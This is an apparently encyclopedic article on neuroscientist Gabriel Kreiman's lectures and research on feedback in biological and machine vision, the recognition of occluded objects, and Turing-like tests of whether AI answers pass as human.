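# Gabriel Kreiman's interviews and lectures on vision, machine intelligence and consciousness

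## Kreiman's career and the record of his public statements

Gabriel Kreiman (born 1971, Buenos Aires) is an Argentine-American neuroscientist and AI researcher who spent most of his career at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital. He became known for recording from single neurons in the brains of epilepsy patients and building computer models of vision. He served as associate director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a joint MIT and Harvard research centre, and in 2014 founded its summer course in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. His book *Biological and Computer Vision* came out in 2021. Since 2025 he has run Engramme, a start-up that builds AI to help people recall their past.

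Kreiman earned his first degree in physical chemistry at the University of Buenos Aires, then did his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology under Christof Koch, a neuroscientist best known for work on consciousness. After completing his doctorate in 2002, Kreiman worked at MIT with Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of the computational study of vision.

When drugs fail to control a person's seizures, surgeons may place electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures start. While the electrodes are in, researchers can show the patient pictures and count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that a single neuron produces. Kreiman (2019), in *Recurrent Computations in Cortex*, a lecture to summer-course students, described one such neuron in a patient's right amygdala. It fired strongly for three of 15 pictures, all of Bill Clinton, and not for other presidents, other faces,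 chairs or animals. Fifteen pictures is a tiny sample of what a person might look at, and Kreiman went on to argue that labels such as "face neuron" or "chair neuron" are the wrong vocabulary.

He also pointed out that the brain areas where he could record, such as the hippocampus, are not strictly visual, since a person with a damaged hippocampus can still see very well. But the hippocampus is very important for memory, so his later move from vision to a memory company is less abrupt than it looks.

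Kreiman is a former Harvard professor and the current chief executive of Engramme, although sources disagree about whether he has left Harvard. Harvard University's *Gabriel Kreiman*, an undated profile, gives his post as Professor of Neurology and Ophthalmology. Bloomberg Law's *Harvard's Kreiman Seeks $100 Million to Build AI Memory Tech* (2026), dated 10 April, describes him as a former Harvard Medical School professor. The dated report deserves more weight because university web pages easily fall out of date (the newest class on the Kreiman Lab site is from 2024). The Harvard Independent's *Harvard's Gabriel Kreiman Thinks Artificial Intelligence Can Fix What the Brain Gets Wrong* reports that he left "last year" and started Engramme with Spandan Madan, a former Harvard doctoral student. That article is also undated, but it covers the same funding talks as Bloomberg Law's, which puts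 it in 2026 and his departure in 2025. He kept some connection with CBMM for a while, introducing the speaker at one of its lectures, Serre's *Vision beyond ImageNet* (2025), on 15 August 2025.

### Lectures and interviews

Kreiman has made most of his public statements about vision and machines to students. The record goes back at least to *Neurons and Models* (Kreiman, 2014), a summer-course lecture from 2 June 2014 on the structure of neurons and ways to model and record them. Two later lectures with long transcripts are the most useful sources for his views in his own words. One is *Computational Roles of Neural Feedback*, from the summer 2015 course that MIT OpenCourseWare put online as *Unit 1. Neural Circuits of Intelligence* (2015). The other is the lecture of 12 August 2019 in which he discussed the Clinton neuron. Both transcripts preserve the qualifications he attached to his claims,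 and the 2019 transcript also includes the audience's objections and his replies.

The exact wording is less reliable. The 2019 transcript misspells Kreiman's surname. It has "gray things" where he clearly meant gratings (striped test patterns), and a "posthumous time histogram" where a neuroscientist would say "post-stimulus". Numbers that he gave off the cuff also need checking. To illustrate that nobody can test a neuron on every possible picture, Kreiman took images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and estimated that a student who never slept would need "a couple of millennia" to show them all. There are 256^10,000 such images, a number with more than 24,000 digits. At his rate of five pictures a second, the student would show only about 3 × 10^11 of them in two thousand years. His estimate is therefore far too low, which makes his point much stronger.

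For 2021 and 2022 the record is mainly video. Kreiman gave lectures titled *How brain computations can inspire new paths in AI* to the summer course on 8 August 2021 (Kreiman, 2021) and 10 August 2022 (Kreiman, 2022). Both recordings have a searchable transcript in the video player. Another filmed lecture, "Deciphering brain codes to build smarter AI", lasts an hour and a quarter. Its page has no date, but the reading list includes the 2021 book. CBMM's written summary covers how people recognise partly hidden objects and how they move their eyes when they search a scene, and it lists visual context, action recognition and image captioning as remaining challenges. The summary is good evidence of what the lecture was about but weak evidence of how firmly Kreiman holds any of it, since the wording is the centre's.

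Dickson (2021) reviewed Kreiman's book for the technology site TechTalks on 10 May 2021, in *Understanding the differences between biological and computer vision*, and The Next Web (2021) republished the review on 23 May. The review mixes Kreiman's remarks to TechTalks with the book's arguments and Dickson's own explanations, so only the direct quotations count as an interview. In one of them, Kreiman said that he is "not a big fan" of copying biology. He said that a model of vision probably does not need units with 20,000 proteins, but that studying behaviour alone gives too little detail. He called the level in between the "Goldilocks resolution".

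In the 2015 transcript, Kreiman told students that the right level of abstraction was "a fundamental open question". For his own work he was content to use what modellers call an integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell as a single point that adds up incoming current and fires a spike when the total crosses a threshold. He acknowledged that this ignores much of what goes on inside the cell. The short press quotation is consistent with this longer statement from six years earlier, so it is more reliable than most isolated quotes.

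From September 2025 the subject changes to memory. Engramme's *News* lists a podcast that month, "The memory singularity", followed by a talk at a Foresight Institute workshop in October, the AI Memory Forum in Palo Alto in November, a Harvard demonstration day in December and the SciMed BioTech Podcast in June 2026. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, hosts a recording from its 2025 neurotechnology workshop, *The Mnemonic Singularity* (Kreiman, 2025). The written accounts of these appearances are mostly blurbs that establish little beyond dates and topics. For example, SciMed gives one paragraph on the difference between searching for something and truly remembering it, and on the ethics of infinite memory. Unlike at Woods Hole, Kreiman is speaking here as the head of a company that is looking for investors.

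Two possible sources add nothing to the record of his views. The Lifeboat Foundation's blog post *Computational Confessions of the Human Brain* (2023) pairs that title with a biography of Kreiman but gives no venue. Brain Inspired, Paul Middlebrooks's podcast on neuroscience and AI, lists no conversation with him among the 2021 episodes in its *All Episodes* archive or the ten recent episodes on The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired* page.

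### How brains and networks recognise a half-hidden object

Much of Kreiman's work on vision concerns what has to happen between light reaching the eye and a person naming what they see. For example, most people would easily recognize a coffee mug even if a laptop hid all but its rim and part of its handle.

Light from the rim and handle reaches the retina, which sends signals through a relay in the middle of the brain (the lateral geniculate nucleus) to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for work that showed that many V1 neurons respond to a bar or edge at one particular angle. They also proposed a simple wiring scheme to explain this. Each relay neuron responds to a small spot of light. If a V1 neuron adds up the outputs of several relay neurons whose spots lie along a line, the total is high only when an edge covers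 the whole line. Other V1 neurons respond to an edge at the same angle even if its position shifts slightly. Kreiman presented this scheme as a basic idea in the field, and added that the problem was "far from solved" after four or five decades.

Signals pass from V1 through further areas to the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces and chairs. This pathway, the ventral visual stream, supports object recognition. (A separate dorsal route deals mainly with motion and location.) By Kreiman's account, each step takes about 10 milliseconds on average, though some neurons in V4, a later area, fire before the slowest ones in V1. Most of the wiring diagram comes from macaque monkeys. Kreiman said in 2019 that "we know almost nothing" about real connections in the human brain.

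A convolutional network is an artificial neural network with a somewhat similar plan. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers. The network lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number above it and adds up the results, so the total is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern. It repeats this across the whole image with the same filter, so a filter for curved edges will pick up the mug's rim wherever the mug stands. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on, until a final layer produces a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the scores fit the labels that people have given to a set of pictures. ImageNet, the standard collection of such pictures, has 1,000 categories, and AlexNet, one of the best-known networks trained on it, has eight layers.

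A network of this sort is feedforward, meaning that signals pass once from input to output, with no loops. Kreiman thinks this is also a fair approximation of roughly the first 100 milliseconds of human vision, and his argument in the 2015 lecture is based on speed. People can recognise an object within about 150 milliseconds, and neurons that respond selectively to complex objects do so within 100 to 150. Signals have to cross several brain areas at 10 milliseconds each, which leaves little time for them to loop repeatedly.

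The half-hidden mug may need longer. A single pass delivers a piece of rim, a piece of handle and a great many edges that belong to the laptop, and the evidence for "mug" could come out weak. In recurrent processing, signals also travel back to earlier stages or sideways within a stage, so that the answer develops over time. A faint guess of "mug" at a late stage could, for example, strengthen the response to those edges that fit a mug, and the next round would then start from better evidence. A simple version in symbols is

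h(t) = f(Wx + Uh(t − 1))

where x is the image, h(t) is the activity of the network at step t, W holds the strengths of the forward connections, U those of the loops, and f is a function that turns each unit's total input into its output. With U at zero the past has no influence and the network is purely feedforward. (Usage varies a little. In 2015 Kreiman kept "recurrent" for the sideways connections and called the backward ones "feedback"; many researchers use the word for both.)

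The brain has the wiring for this. A neuron in V1 receives more connections from its neighbours and from higher areas than from the relay below it. It is much less clear what all those connections do, which was the main question of the 2015 lecture. Kreiman suggested studying three things: the signals that the next visual area, V2, sends back to V1, the search for a known target in a crowded scene (he mentioned *Where's Waldo?*), and the recognition of heavily occluded objects. On the last of these he said only that feedback "may be playing an important role". Experiments that separate the first pass from what comes later are needed to show whether recognising the mug depends on these loops, because the anatomy alone can't show that.

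Kreiman has also used convolutional networks as experimental tools. In work with the Harvard neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone, his group ran a version of AlexNet backwards to turn lists of features into pictures. They showed the pictures to a macaque, measured how fast a neuron fired, and used a search algorithm to generate new pictures from those that produced the strongest responses. They had first tested the method on units inside artificial networks. For a unit that helps AlexNet recognise honeycombs, it generated a picture that produced a stronger response than any of the 1.4 million in ImageNet.

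The method also worked in monkeys, though not every time. Kreiman showed results for two neurons that the group had also tested with 2,550 natural images. The evolved picture drove one neuron more strongly than any of those images did, and came close to doing so for the other. He declined to say what the evolved pictures depicted, and treated them as combinations of features that happen to drive the cell. He told the students that Livingstone probably disagreed with him about that. A convolutional network fitted to a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs could predict its responses to such photographs reasonably well, but Kreiman said that even some of the best models did not do well on the evolved pictures.

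### The disputes

Kreiman leans towards seeing that failure as a sign that the models lack something basic, rather than as a gap that a larger network and more data would close. He told the 2019 class that the field had "a very, very long way to go" before algorithms could understand a picture as people do. But he was judging the systems of 2019, so it matters which of the weaknesses he named were specific to them and which would affect any machine that learns from labelled images.

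People also disagree about what a successful imitation proves. In a Turing-like test, a judge decides whether an answer came from a human or a machine. Kreiman and his colleagues have run such tests on vision and language tasks. According to Engramme, *Nature Human Behaviour* has accepted the study. If judges can't tell the difference, the machine's answers resemble human ones, but the test doesn't show whether the machine reached them in a human way, or whether it understands or experiences anything.

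Kreiman argued in 2015 that millions of years of evolution have produced fast and robust ways to solve problems such as vision, so people who work out how brain circuits do it should be able to write the method as computer code. Early findings about the visual cortex helped to inspire convolutional networks, but a sceptic can still doubt that the next advance in AI will come from neuroscience.

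## Biological and computer vision: what Kreiman says machines lack

Kreiman's case for learning from the brain starts with things that people see easily but the image classifiers of the 2010s missed. In 2019 and 2021 he used a photograph of Barack Obama pressing a foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer must know that a scale measures weight, that a foot adds to the reading, that many people are self-conscious about their weight, and that the man on the scale hasn't noticed what the others are laughing at. Kreiman told Dickson in 2021 that "no current architecture can do this."

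He thought computer vision was missing horizontal (sideways) connections, which he said "may be critical" for completing patterns, and top-down connections, which he called "probably essential" for prediction, attention and context. He also wanted networks that could answer any question about an image. People can count the objects in a scene, name their colours or describe how they interact, whereas engineers at the time mostly built a separate network for each job. People also take in a picture like Obama's over several glances, moving their eyes from 200 to 300 milliseconds after it appears, and they use what they know about the world.

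In his 2019 lecture, Kreiman discussed a Microsoft captioning program that had correctly described a tourist photograph as a group of people standing in front of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. He was impressed, since the people were only a few pixels each, but he suspected that the program relied on the statistics of its training pictures, because there are many near-identical photographs of the tower, and a lot of blue suggests an outdoor scene, which often includes a group of people. When he scrambled a similar picture, the program's caption no longer mentioned the tower but still described a person standing in front of a building.

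The machines of 2019 failed at these tasks, but it is much harder to establish that they failed because they lacked brain-like loops. Kreiman's best evidence for that comes from occlusion.

### Recognising an object from fragments

Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014), with Kreiman as last author, recorded from 1,699 electrodes in 18 epilepsy patients for *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*. Each patient saw a grey picture for 150 milliseconds and then pressed a button for animal, chair, face, fruit or vehicle. In about 70% of trials, the object showed only through a few randomly placed soft-edged holes, or "bubbles". The researchers adjusted the number of bubbles so that each patient would get about 80% right. On average, 18% of the object was visible.

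Most of the electrodes lay outside the visual cortex, so the main timing result comes from only 22 electrodes, whose signals distinguished the categories for both whole and partial objects. For whole objects, the signals began to differ between categories after a median of 155 milliseconds. Partial objects took another 117 milliseconds by one statistical method and 158 by another. Some of this delay could come from contrast, which differed between the two kinds of picture and affects how fast the visual system responds. But delays of 73 and 93 milliseconds remained in six patients who saw pictures with matched contrast.

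Kreiman told his 2019 class that the delay was about 50 milliseconds, while the 2014 paper's main estimate is about 100. The estimate depends on the pictures and the method, so the existence of a delay is better established than its length.

A delay doesn't prove that there are loops. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that even a one-way network of real neurons settles gradually on its response. Weak input might also take longer to get through. Tang and colleagues had a reasonable answer to this. Electrodes in early visual areas showed no significant delay, and the delays grew towards the later areas, so the signal did not start out slow.

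The group got a second line of evidence by trying to interrupt the loops. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, made 13,000 partial pictures of 325 objects and showed them to volunteers for 25 to 150 milliseconds. People chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when 10% was visible. Guessing would give 20%. In half the experiment, a patch of visual noise, called a backward mask, followed the picture. The mask is meant to disrupt signals returning from later visual areas without affecting the first pass, which has already moved on by the time the noise arrives. It badly hurt recognition of partial objects at exposures of 100 milliseconds or less, but affected recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposures.

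Kreiman told the 2019 class that he was "not completely convinced" that masks work this way. The link between masking and the brain recordings is also weak. Masks tended to impair recognition most for pictures that produced later neural responses, but the correlation was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation, and it came from two electrodes. *Beyond core object recognition*, a 2019 study that used magnetic recordings from outside the head, gives the link some support because it found the same combination of delayed responses and vulnerability to masks.

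More recent work from Kreiman's lab supports the same conclusion. *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain* (Casile, 2025) reports brain recordings from patients as they looked at fragments that people can only just recognise, and at slightly reduced versions that they can't. The two are very similar pixel by pixel. Recognition was accompanied by signals passing in both directions between frontal and temporal areas. After patients had seen the full object, they became much better at interpreting the reduced fragments, and responses in the temporal cortex also changed. These findings are about brains and don't test what current AI models can do.

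### A network that fills in the gaps

The 2017 study also compared people with machines. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features AlexNet computes, using only whole objects, and then tested it on partial ones. AlexNet did about as well as people on whole objects but significantly worse whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. Four newer feedforward networks had the same problem.

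The researchers then added loops to AlexNet's next-to-last layer by connecting each of its 4,096 units to all the others. They set the strengths of these connections with a method based on John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory. A toy version with four units shows how it works. Suppose the network should remember the pattern

p = (+1, +1, −1, −1)

and the connection between units i and j has strength p_i × p_j, with no unit connected to itself. Now start the network with the last unit wrong, at (+1, +1, −1, +1). The last unit receives (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3 from the other three, so it flips to −1. The others receive +1, +1 and −1, so they stay as they are. The network has restored the whole pattern from a damaged one, and it will now stay there. Such a resting point is called an attractor.

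In the real model, each whole object had its own attractor, and the model started from the features of the partial object. The loops raised accuracy to 57%, significantly above AlexNet without them, though people remained much better at faces. The model also reproduced the effect of masking. Its accuracy was 37% when the researchers fed it the noise after two steps and 58% when they waited 256 steps.

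The improvement itself may not mean much, because Hopfield networks are designed to complete patterns. Kreiman agreed in 2019 that he had chosen one because mathematicians can show that it corrects errors. He liked that it needed no training on partial pictures. A second version, which the group trained on such pictures, matched human performance. But unlike those in a Hopfield network, its connections weren't symmetric, and Kreiman said it was very unclear whether it had attractors at all. So the version that performs best may not work the way the theory describes.

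### Why a deeper network can do the same job

Anything that a recurrent network does in a fixed number of steps, a feedforward network can do too. Take the formula from the previous section, h(t) = f(Wx + Uh(t − 1)), start with h(0) = 0, and write out three steps:

h(3) = f(Wx + U f(Wx + U f(Wx)))

There is no loop left in this expression. The innermost f is a first layer, the next is a second layer that also receives the image directly, and the outermost is a third. Researchers call this conversion of a loop into layers "unrolling". Kreiman accepts it, and told his students that "there's nothing completely magical about recurrent connections".

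He gave two reasons to prefer them anyway. One is economy. Connecting 4,096 units to one another takes about 16.8 million connections, however many steps the network runs. If a brain had to lay out 256 steps as separate layers, it would need about 4.3 billion. This is a strong argument about brains, which have to grow and feed every connection. It is weaker for computers, which can store one set of numbers and use it in every layer. (Kreiman admitted that a company with "infinite power" might not care.)

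His other reason is flexibility. A recurrent network can stop early on an easy picture and keep going on a hard one, while an ordinary feedforward network always runs all its layers. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent network that stops once its confidence reaches a set threshold. By changing that threshold, its designers could roughly match the accuracy of several feedforward networks of different sizes, using the same average amount of computation. This adaptability is useful, but the loops did not make the network more accurate for the same amount of computation.

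The most direct challenge to Kreiman's position is *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, by Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026). They trained 23 network designs on pictures in which one item, such as a bag or a boot, hid 50 to 75% of another. Recurrent networks did better than feedforward networks with the same number of layers. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent ones and nearly matched the best. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of processing steps between input and output, whether those were layers or passes through a recurrent loop, and little on the total number of parameters. The benefit of more steps levelled off after about eight.

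Kang and colleagues did find that recurrent networks recognised the hidden object better if they first had to name the object in front, a process called explaining away. In the example of the half-hidden mug, a network that has identified the laptop can attribute the mug's missing parts to the laptop covering them. This process naturally suits recurrent networks, but feedforward networks showed the same benefit when the researchers made them name the front object at an earlier layer, so the order of the steps matters more than recurrence.

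People seem to do something similar. In an online experiment, participants identified the hidden object correctly 76.5% of the time if they had just seen the front object by itself, and 72.5% if they had seen a random one. Only 41 of 182 participants passed the quality checks. This fits a result from Tang and colleagues, whose volunteers did better when a visible black surface covered the object than when they saw only loose fragments.

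The two sets of network results are compatible, because Kang and colleagues trained their networks on occluded pictures and Kreiman's group, in its main tests, did not. Kreiman regards such training as a kind of cheating. He doubts that people need to have seen half-hidden chairs before they can recognise one, and his group's volunteers could categorise unfamiliar shapes from fragments. He conceded that a feedforward network trained on occluded pictures did about as well on his small set, but expected it to struggle with all of ImageNet.

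His standard seems too strict. People spend their whole lives looking at partly hidden objects, so a network that has only seen whole ones is at an unfair disadvantage. The tests with unfamiliar shapes show that people can apply the general skill to new objects, and it is fair to expect the same of a machine. There is some evidence that the right training can replace loops in related tasks. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step...*, describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which feedforward networks learned to link fragments into outlines. They did best after training on gently curved lines, which people also detect most easily.

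### Feedback, search and context

Feedback has a more modest role in Kreiman's other examples. In his 2015 lecture, he described experiments with Richard Born of Harvard Medical School, whose group cooled areas V2 and V3 in monkeys until those areas were largely silent and recorded what happened in V1. The V1 neurons kept their preferred angles, and their first responses didn't change. Differences appeared about 10 milliseconds later. A V1 neuron normally responds less once a stimulus grows past a certain size, and this suppression was weaker without feedback.

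Cooling is better evidence than masking because the experimenters know which areas they have switched off. But the result fits a view that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue against, in which the forward pass does most of the processing and the loops make adjustments. If that view is right, engineers could get most of the benefit without copying the loops.

Visual search is a good example of an adjustment that makes a large difference. Someone looking for a top hat has to favour hat-like features everywhere in the scene, because they don't yet know where to look. Kreiman's 2015 model did this by multiplying the features at each location by those of the target, and then normalising so that bright objects would not win automatically. A simple version of the score is

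score = (target features × local features) ÷ (sum of local features)

Suppose a bright lamp has a strength of 8 for roundness and 4 for a flat brim, and a dim hat has 1 and 3. If only the brim matters, the lamp scores higher before normalisation, by 4 to 3. Normalisation divides each score by the object's total strength, so the hat then scores higher, with 3/4 against 4/12. The model checks the location with the highest score, and if the target isn't there, it excludes that location and moves to the next.

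It found the target on the first look about 60% of the time and almost always within five looks, far better than looking at random. Models that only picked out the most conspicuous objects failed. Kreiman called his model "far from perfect", partly because it processed the whole scene at equal sharpness, whereas human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. *Finding any Waldo* (2018), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, is on CBMM's reading list for one of his later lectures. It addresses "zero-shot" search, in which the model has had no training on the target.

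The search model needs information about the goal, which an engineer can supply as a second input instead of feeding it back from a later stage of vision. Current vision-language models receive a question in words along with the image and can compare the two as they process them.

Context raises a different problem, because it can help a machine get the right answer for the wrong reason. In a draft chapter of his book, Kreiman, in *Biological and Computer Vision*, calls the correlations between objects and their surroundings "a confound or a useful property", depending on the task. A kitchen makes a mug more likely, and a sensible viewer should use that. But if every training picture labelled "drinking" contains a glass and no other picture does, a network can score perfectly by detecting glasses. A proper test would include people who hold a glass without drinking. Kreiman and his colleagues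 took up these problems in two papers from 2020, *Putting visual object recognition in context* and *Can deep learning recognize subtle human activities?*

### What current models can and can't do

Machines have since overcome most of the failures Kreiman describes in his lectures. He complained that no single network could answer many kinds of question about an image, but multimodal language models now do this. He partly anticipated the change in the 2021 interview, where he expected "major exciting efforts" to put language and logic into vision models and vision into language models.

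Captions have also improved a great deal. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared older captioning systems with multimodal models on everyday photographs and on a set that the older systems found harder. The older systems often recognised something relevant but left it out of the description. The newer ones rarely did so on either set, but they still made other errors. Gemini, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun in one picture. The comparison shows that models now report the important parts of a scene, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise an object where it doesn't belong.

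The Obama photograph is no longer much of a test either, because Dickson's article prints it next to an explanation of the joke, and a model may have been trained on that article. Kreiman made the same point about the Leaning Tower, saying that a system trained on enough copies of a picture can caption it correctly without understanding it.

AI models still had trouble with partly hidden objects in 2025. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 multimodal models questions about such objects and found that they did much worse than people. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering still did worse than people. *CAPTURe* (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to count the objects in a partly hidden pattern. The models did worse when part of the pattern was hidden, while people made very few errors. But the models also struggled when the whole pattern was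 visible, so some of their errors came from poor counting.

Both studies predate today's models, so they can't show that the gap still exists. They also required more than Kreiman's experiments did. Naming a chair from fragments is a different task from working out how many chairs are behind a wall, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

Relations between objects are another weak point. In an older test called Winoground, a model has to match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, as in "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog". Even strong models did poorly because they largely ignored word order. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), language models now reason well about space once a scene has been turned into symbols, such as a list of which object is left of which. They are much less reliable when language has to preserve exact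 shapes and distances. This may be why reasoning at length didn't solve the occlusion problem, since extra steps in words can't recover visual detail that the words have already lost. Kreiman's own lab has also begun to study relations. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) starts from the fact that people readily apply an abstract relation to new cases.

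These tests can't show whether the models fall short because they lack loops, since the models also differ in size, training data and other ways. A better experiment would train recurrent and feedforward networks on the same pictures with the same amount of computation. The training set would include many partly hidden objects, but none from the categories in the final test. If the feedforward networks then recognised new objects at 10% visibility as well as people do, the engineering case for recurrence would depend on whether it was more efficient. If only the recurrent networks did, Kreiman would have the evidence for recurrence that his 2017 study couldn't provide.

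The brain could use loops even if machines don't need them. To test that, researchers could check whether the pictures that take a recurrent network the most steps also take people the longest to recognise and are the most disrupted by masks. They could also silence feedback directly. In 2015 Kreiman hoped that optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, would let researchers turn off only the V2 neurons that send signals back to V1. Researchers could similarly silence feedback between later visual areas while a monkey tries to recognise a half-hidden object, to see whether the monkey needs those signals.

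## Turing tests and consciousness: what imitation shows

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. If the judge can't reliably tell them apart, Turing suggested, people should call the machine intelligent. Philosophers have raised objections ever since. John Searle imagined someone who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. Ned Block argued that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table.

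Kreiman has put his name to two different views of what passing a Turing test would prove. In *Toward a World with Intelligent Machines That Can Interpret the Visual World*, a chapter of his 2021 book, he called the test "the standard goal to assess intelligence" and complained about critics who define intelligence as whatever computers can't do yet. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues are more cautious in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), on which Kreiman is the last author. They measure how well machines pass as human but expressly decline to treat the result as a measure of general intelligence. The paper doesn't show that Kreiman changed his mind, because it has 23 authors and may reflect a compromise.

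### A Turing test for vision

The book describes a visual version of the Turing test. A judge picks any image, such as a photograph, a Kandinsky or a frame from a Disney film, and asks any question about it. The judge might ask how many people are in it, whether John looks happy or whether the picture is funny. A machine passes if nobody can distinguish its answers from a person's.

Kreiman wanted to keep language out of the Turing test for vision. He pointed out that he couldn't answer questions in Chinese, but that this didn't mean his eyesight was faulty. He also insisted that the range of questions be unlimited, so a program would fail if all it could do was recognise John better than John's friends do, or label every pixel correctly. Researchers could set easier versions, with a rat, a one-year-old or an expert birdwatcher as the standard. He thought algorithms were still far from passing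 the full test, and he said that success would show only that they interpret images as people do "from a behavioral standpoint".

The later study includes three vision tasks, but none of them lets the judge choose the question. A machine could therefore do well on all three and still fail the test in the book.

### How the study measured imitation

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents, then ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In three language tasks, people and machines wrote captions for images, gave a one-word association to a cue, or held a conversation of up to 24 messages. In the vision tasks, they named the main colour of an image, listed three things they saw in it, or produced a sequence of eye movements across it. Half the answers came from humans, and each judge saw one answer or dialogue at a time and decided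 whether it came from a human or a machine.

The summary measure is imitation detectability:

D = ½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

Here p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges called human, and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they called machine. For captions the shares were 0.67 and 0.46, so D = (0.67 + 0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.57. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.0.

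| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | D, human judges | D, trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | higher than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | lower than people |
| Objects seen | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

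A score near 0.5 doesn't always mean that the machine is a good imitator. A judge who answers "human" every time gets all the human answers right and all the machine answers wrong, so D = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The reason is easier to see if p(M|M) is written as 1 − p(H|M), where p(H|M) is the share of machine answers judged human:

D = ½ + ½ [p(H|H) − p(H|M)]

D depends only on the difference between the shares of human and machine answers that judges call "human". For captions, these shares were 67% and 54%, so D exceeded chance by half of the 13-point gap, or 0.065. A general tendency to answer "human" doesn't affect D, but judges who aren't trying would pull it towards chance. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues included obvious fakes, such as a caption that repeated one word. Judges caught more than 75% of these on average, so most were paying attention.

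The eye-movement result is harder to trust. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over the wrong image, judges did no better than chance. They noticed only obvious oddities, such as a gaze that never left one random spot. If people can't tell whether a gaze pattern fits a picture, their failure to spot a machine's pattern is weak evidence that it is humanlike.

D can also fall below 0.5, which means judges took the machine for human more often than they did real people. GPT-4o, tested on all six tasks without special training, scored from 0.44 for listing objects to 0.56 for eye movements. On the conversation task, an older chatbot called Blenderbot passed as human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, compared with 64% for two people talking to each other.

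It is unclear whether *Nature Human Behaviour* has published its version of the study yet. The latest preprint is dated 7 September 2025, and Harvard D3, a research institute at the university, cites that version.

### Why simple programs made better judges

Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, a decades-old kind of classifier. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and the classifier finds the boundary that best separates the human lists from the machine ones. The caption judge did far better than people, even though it had no access to the images. In conversations, the AI judge also did better than people, although it received one sentence at a time and they read the whole exchange.

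The programs seem to have picked up on different cues than people did. Blenderbot was the hardest chatbot for human judges to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Its conversations may have read naturally as a whole while its individual sentences had a recognisable statistical pattern. Simple counts of word length, punctuation and parts of speech did not reliably separate human answers from machine ones, so any such pattern must be subtler.

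Much of the classifiers' advantage came from training. They had learned from thousands of labelled answers, while most of the people had no training. Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the small number of examples that people saw in a separate experiment with feedback. People then did better on captions and colours, the two were about equal on conversations, and the classifiers kept their lead on the other three tasks. The classifiers also did less well against machines that were not in their training data. They still beat people on captions and word association, but fell slightly behind on conversation. This last result is the most relevant to detecting chatbots automatically, because a detector in the real world would face new models all the time.

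According to the abstract, imitation also had little correlation with standard measures of AI performance. The evidence comes mainly from captions, where researchers usually score a machine by how closely its wording matches captions that people wrote. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing as human. In object detection, however, the best imitator also did very well on the usual accuracy measure. The weak correlation is therefore well supported for captions, but less so for AI performance in general.

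How well a machine imitates people should differ somewhat from how accurate it is, because people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A machine that labels it a wolf is wrong, but it has imitated people correctly.

### Reading a dialogue and asking the questions

In the conversation task, judges read finished dialogues on set topics such as sports and films. They couldn't ask questions, and the speakers weren't trying to expose each other. Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app for a live version, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5, then decided which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the people tried to pass as machines.

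The live judges could choose awkward questions and compare two answers to each. GPT-3.5 might also respond to questions about politics or violence by saying that it was an artificial intelligence program and couldn't answer. People typed on phones, so their answers differed in length and timing from the machine's, even though the researchers had added delays and word limits to hide the difference. Some of these clues came from the company's safety training and the app's design, and had little to do with how well the model could converse.

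A follow-up supports that explanation. The group replaced GPT-3.5 with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards they had switched off, and ran 188 new trials with 28 people. Judges were no longer always right in conversations of up to eight exchanges, though they improved as the conversations got longer.

Newer models have passed a stricter live test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 students and online workers play 1,023 five-minute games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side and picked which one they thought was human. The interrogator couldn't choose both, which avoids the problem of a judge who always says "human".

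Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of games, and Llama 3.1 in 56%. To check that people weren't just guessing, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which interrogators picked in 23% of its games.

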